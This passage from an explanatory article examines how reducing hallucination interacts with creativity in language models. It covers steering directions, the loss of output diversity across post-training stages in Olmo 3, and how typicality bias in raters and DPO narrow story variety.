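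Some of the corrected answers had not been inventions in the first place. Asked in which decade of the 17th century the New Model Army was created, Qwen originally answered "1645", the right year, but it received credit only after the removal, when it answered "1640s". Asked what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of, it first said "clothing", which is true but less specific than "skirt". The test required an exact match with a reference answer, so part of the gain may reflect closer attention to the question rather than fewer false claims. Other corrections fixed factual errors, such as changing the host of the 2006 World Cup from Italy to Germany. Removing any one of three components fixed that error, so the model was probably already close to giving the right answer.

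The creativity direction may partly reflect uncertainty rather than imagination. Stories with unusual plots and wrong answers to hard questions may both involve more uncertainty than ordinary stories and correct answers, and this alone could make the two directions similar. The control is also less reassuring in Qwen, where the direction for film reviews, which should be unrelated, had a similarity of −0.46. At three quarters of the maximum strength, adding the creativity direction lowered accuracy and made stories less surprising in both models.

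Even with a similarity of 0.74, much of the creativity direction is not shared with the hallucination direction. If the creativity direction has length 1, the part at right angles to the hallucination direction has length √(1 − 0.74²), or about 0.67. For Llama, it is about 0.72. Researchers could test the claim directly by adding only this part and checking whether stories still become more surprising while factual answers stay the same, but nobody seems to have tried this.

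Training might also separate factual tasks from creative ones, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' fine-tuning method preserved refusals and FLAME did not apply its factual preferences to requests for stories. Glazer and colleagues suggest similar remedies for creativity, including different internal routes for the two kinds of task, clearer framing in the prompt and new training objectives.

A system could already use these interventions selectively, subtracting the creativity direction when someone asks a trivia question and leaving it in place when someone asks for a story. Sorting by request doesn't help with writing that needs both invention and accuracy, such as a historical novel with invented conversations but real dates. The experiments tested stories and short factual answers separately, so they provide little evidence about such writing.

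### How later training narrows stories

Current models write stories that resemble each other, but training for accuracy is not the obvious cause. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) analyzed 20,000 stories written by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included character names, places and professions, and more than half featured a lighthouse. The frequency of such stories in the available training data could not explain the pattern. The paper speculates that training to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content contributes to it.

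In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured their semantic diversity. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
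|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its variety when it learned to imitate answers from just two other models. The assistant version, whose examples came from more sources, lost much more during preference training. Janiak and colleagues also found that preference training mostly reduced semantic diversity compared with fine-tuning alone. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

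The last row is the most relevant to accuracy. These versions skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, mostly with rewards for correct mathematics, working code or following instructions, and they kept nearly all of their variety. Rewarding correct results therefore need not make a model's output uniform. However, these versions scored 50% to 61% on school mathematics, against 80% and 93% for the fully trained versions, so the comparison does not prove that a model can become highly accurate without losing variety.

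Part of the variety lost on such tasks came from wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all the missing variety had come from wrong programs. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on a test of following instructions, 83% did.

Stories have no correct answer, so no such division is possible for them. After full training, the semantic diversity of Olmo's stories fell by about 63%, although a model judge chose them over the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons. In the reasoning version, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over the same training. The model used more varied words to tell more similar stories, so measuring only lexical diversity would have suggested an improvement.

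One cause of the narrowing is that raters tend to favour the more predictable of two answers even when both are equally correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. Because of it, preference training can remove variety without improving accuracy.

The training formula then magnifies the preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that standard preference training greatly over-represents the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one of two endings, and the model originally writes each equally often. In the standard theory behind DPO, the ideal trained model favours the popular ending by odds of:

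(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

The DPO setting β limits how far the model drifts during training. At a common value of 0.1, a mild preference for one ending becomes odds of about 58 to 1, so the less popular ending almost disappears. With β at 1, the model would use the less popular ending 40% of the time. The paper's altered training objective preserves more variety.

The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other remedies. One keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting training pairs, and the other rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. Zhang and colleagues' method needs no training. The user asks the model for several possible answers with their probabilities, which brings out alternatives that a request for one answer would rarely produce.

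It is harder to tell whether the resulting stories are better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which model judges agreed poorly with professional writers and preferred a typical AI style to less predictable human writing. The 97% win rate for Olmo's stories may therefore partly reflect a preference for their sameness. Glazer and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings to choose creativity-critical components, and those ratings may have had the same bias.
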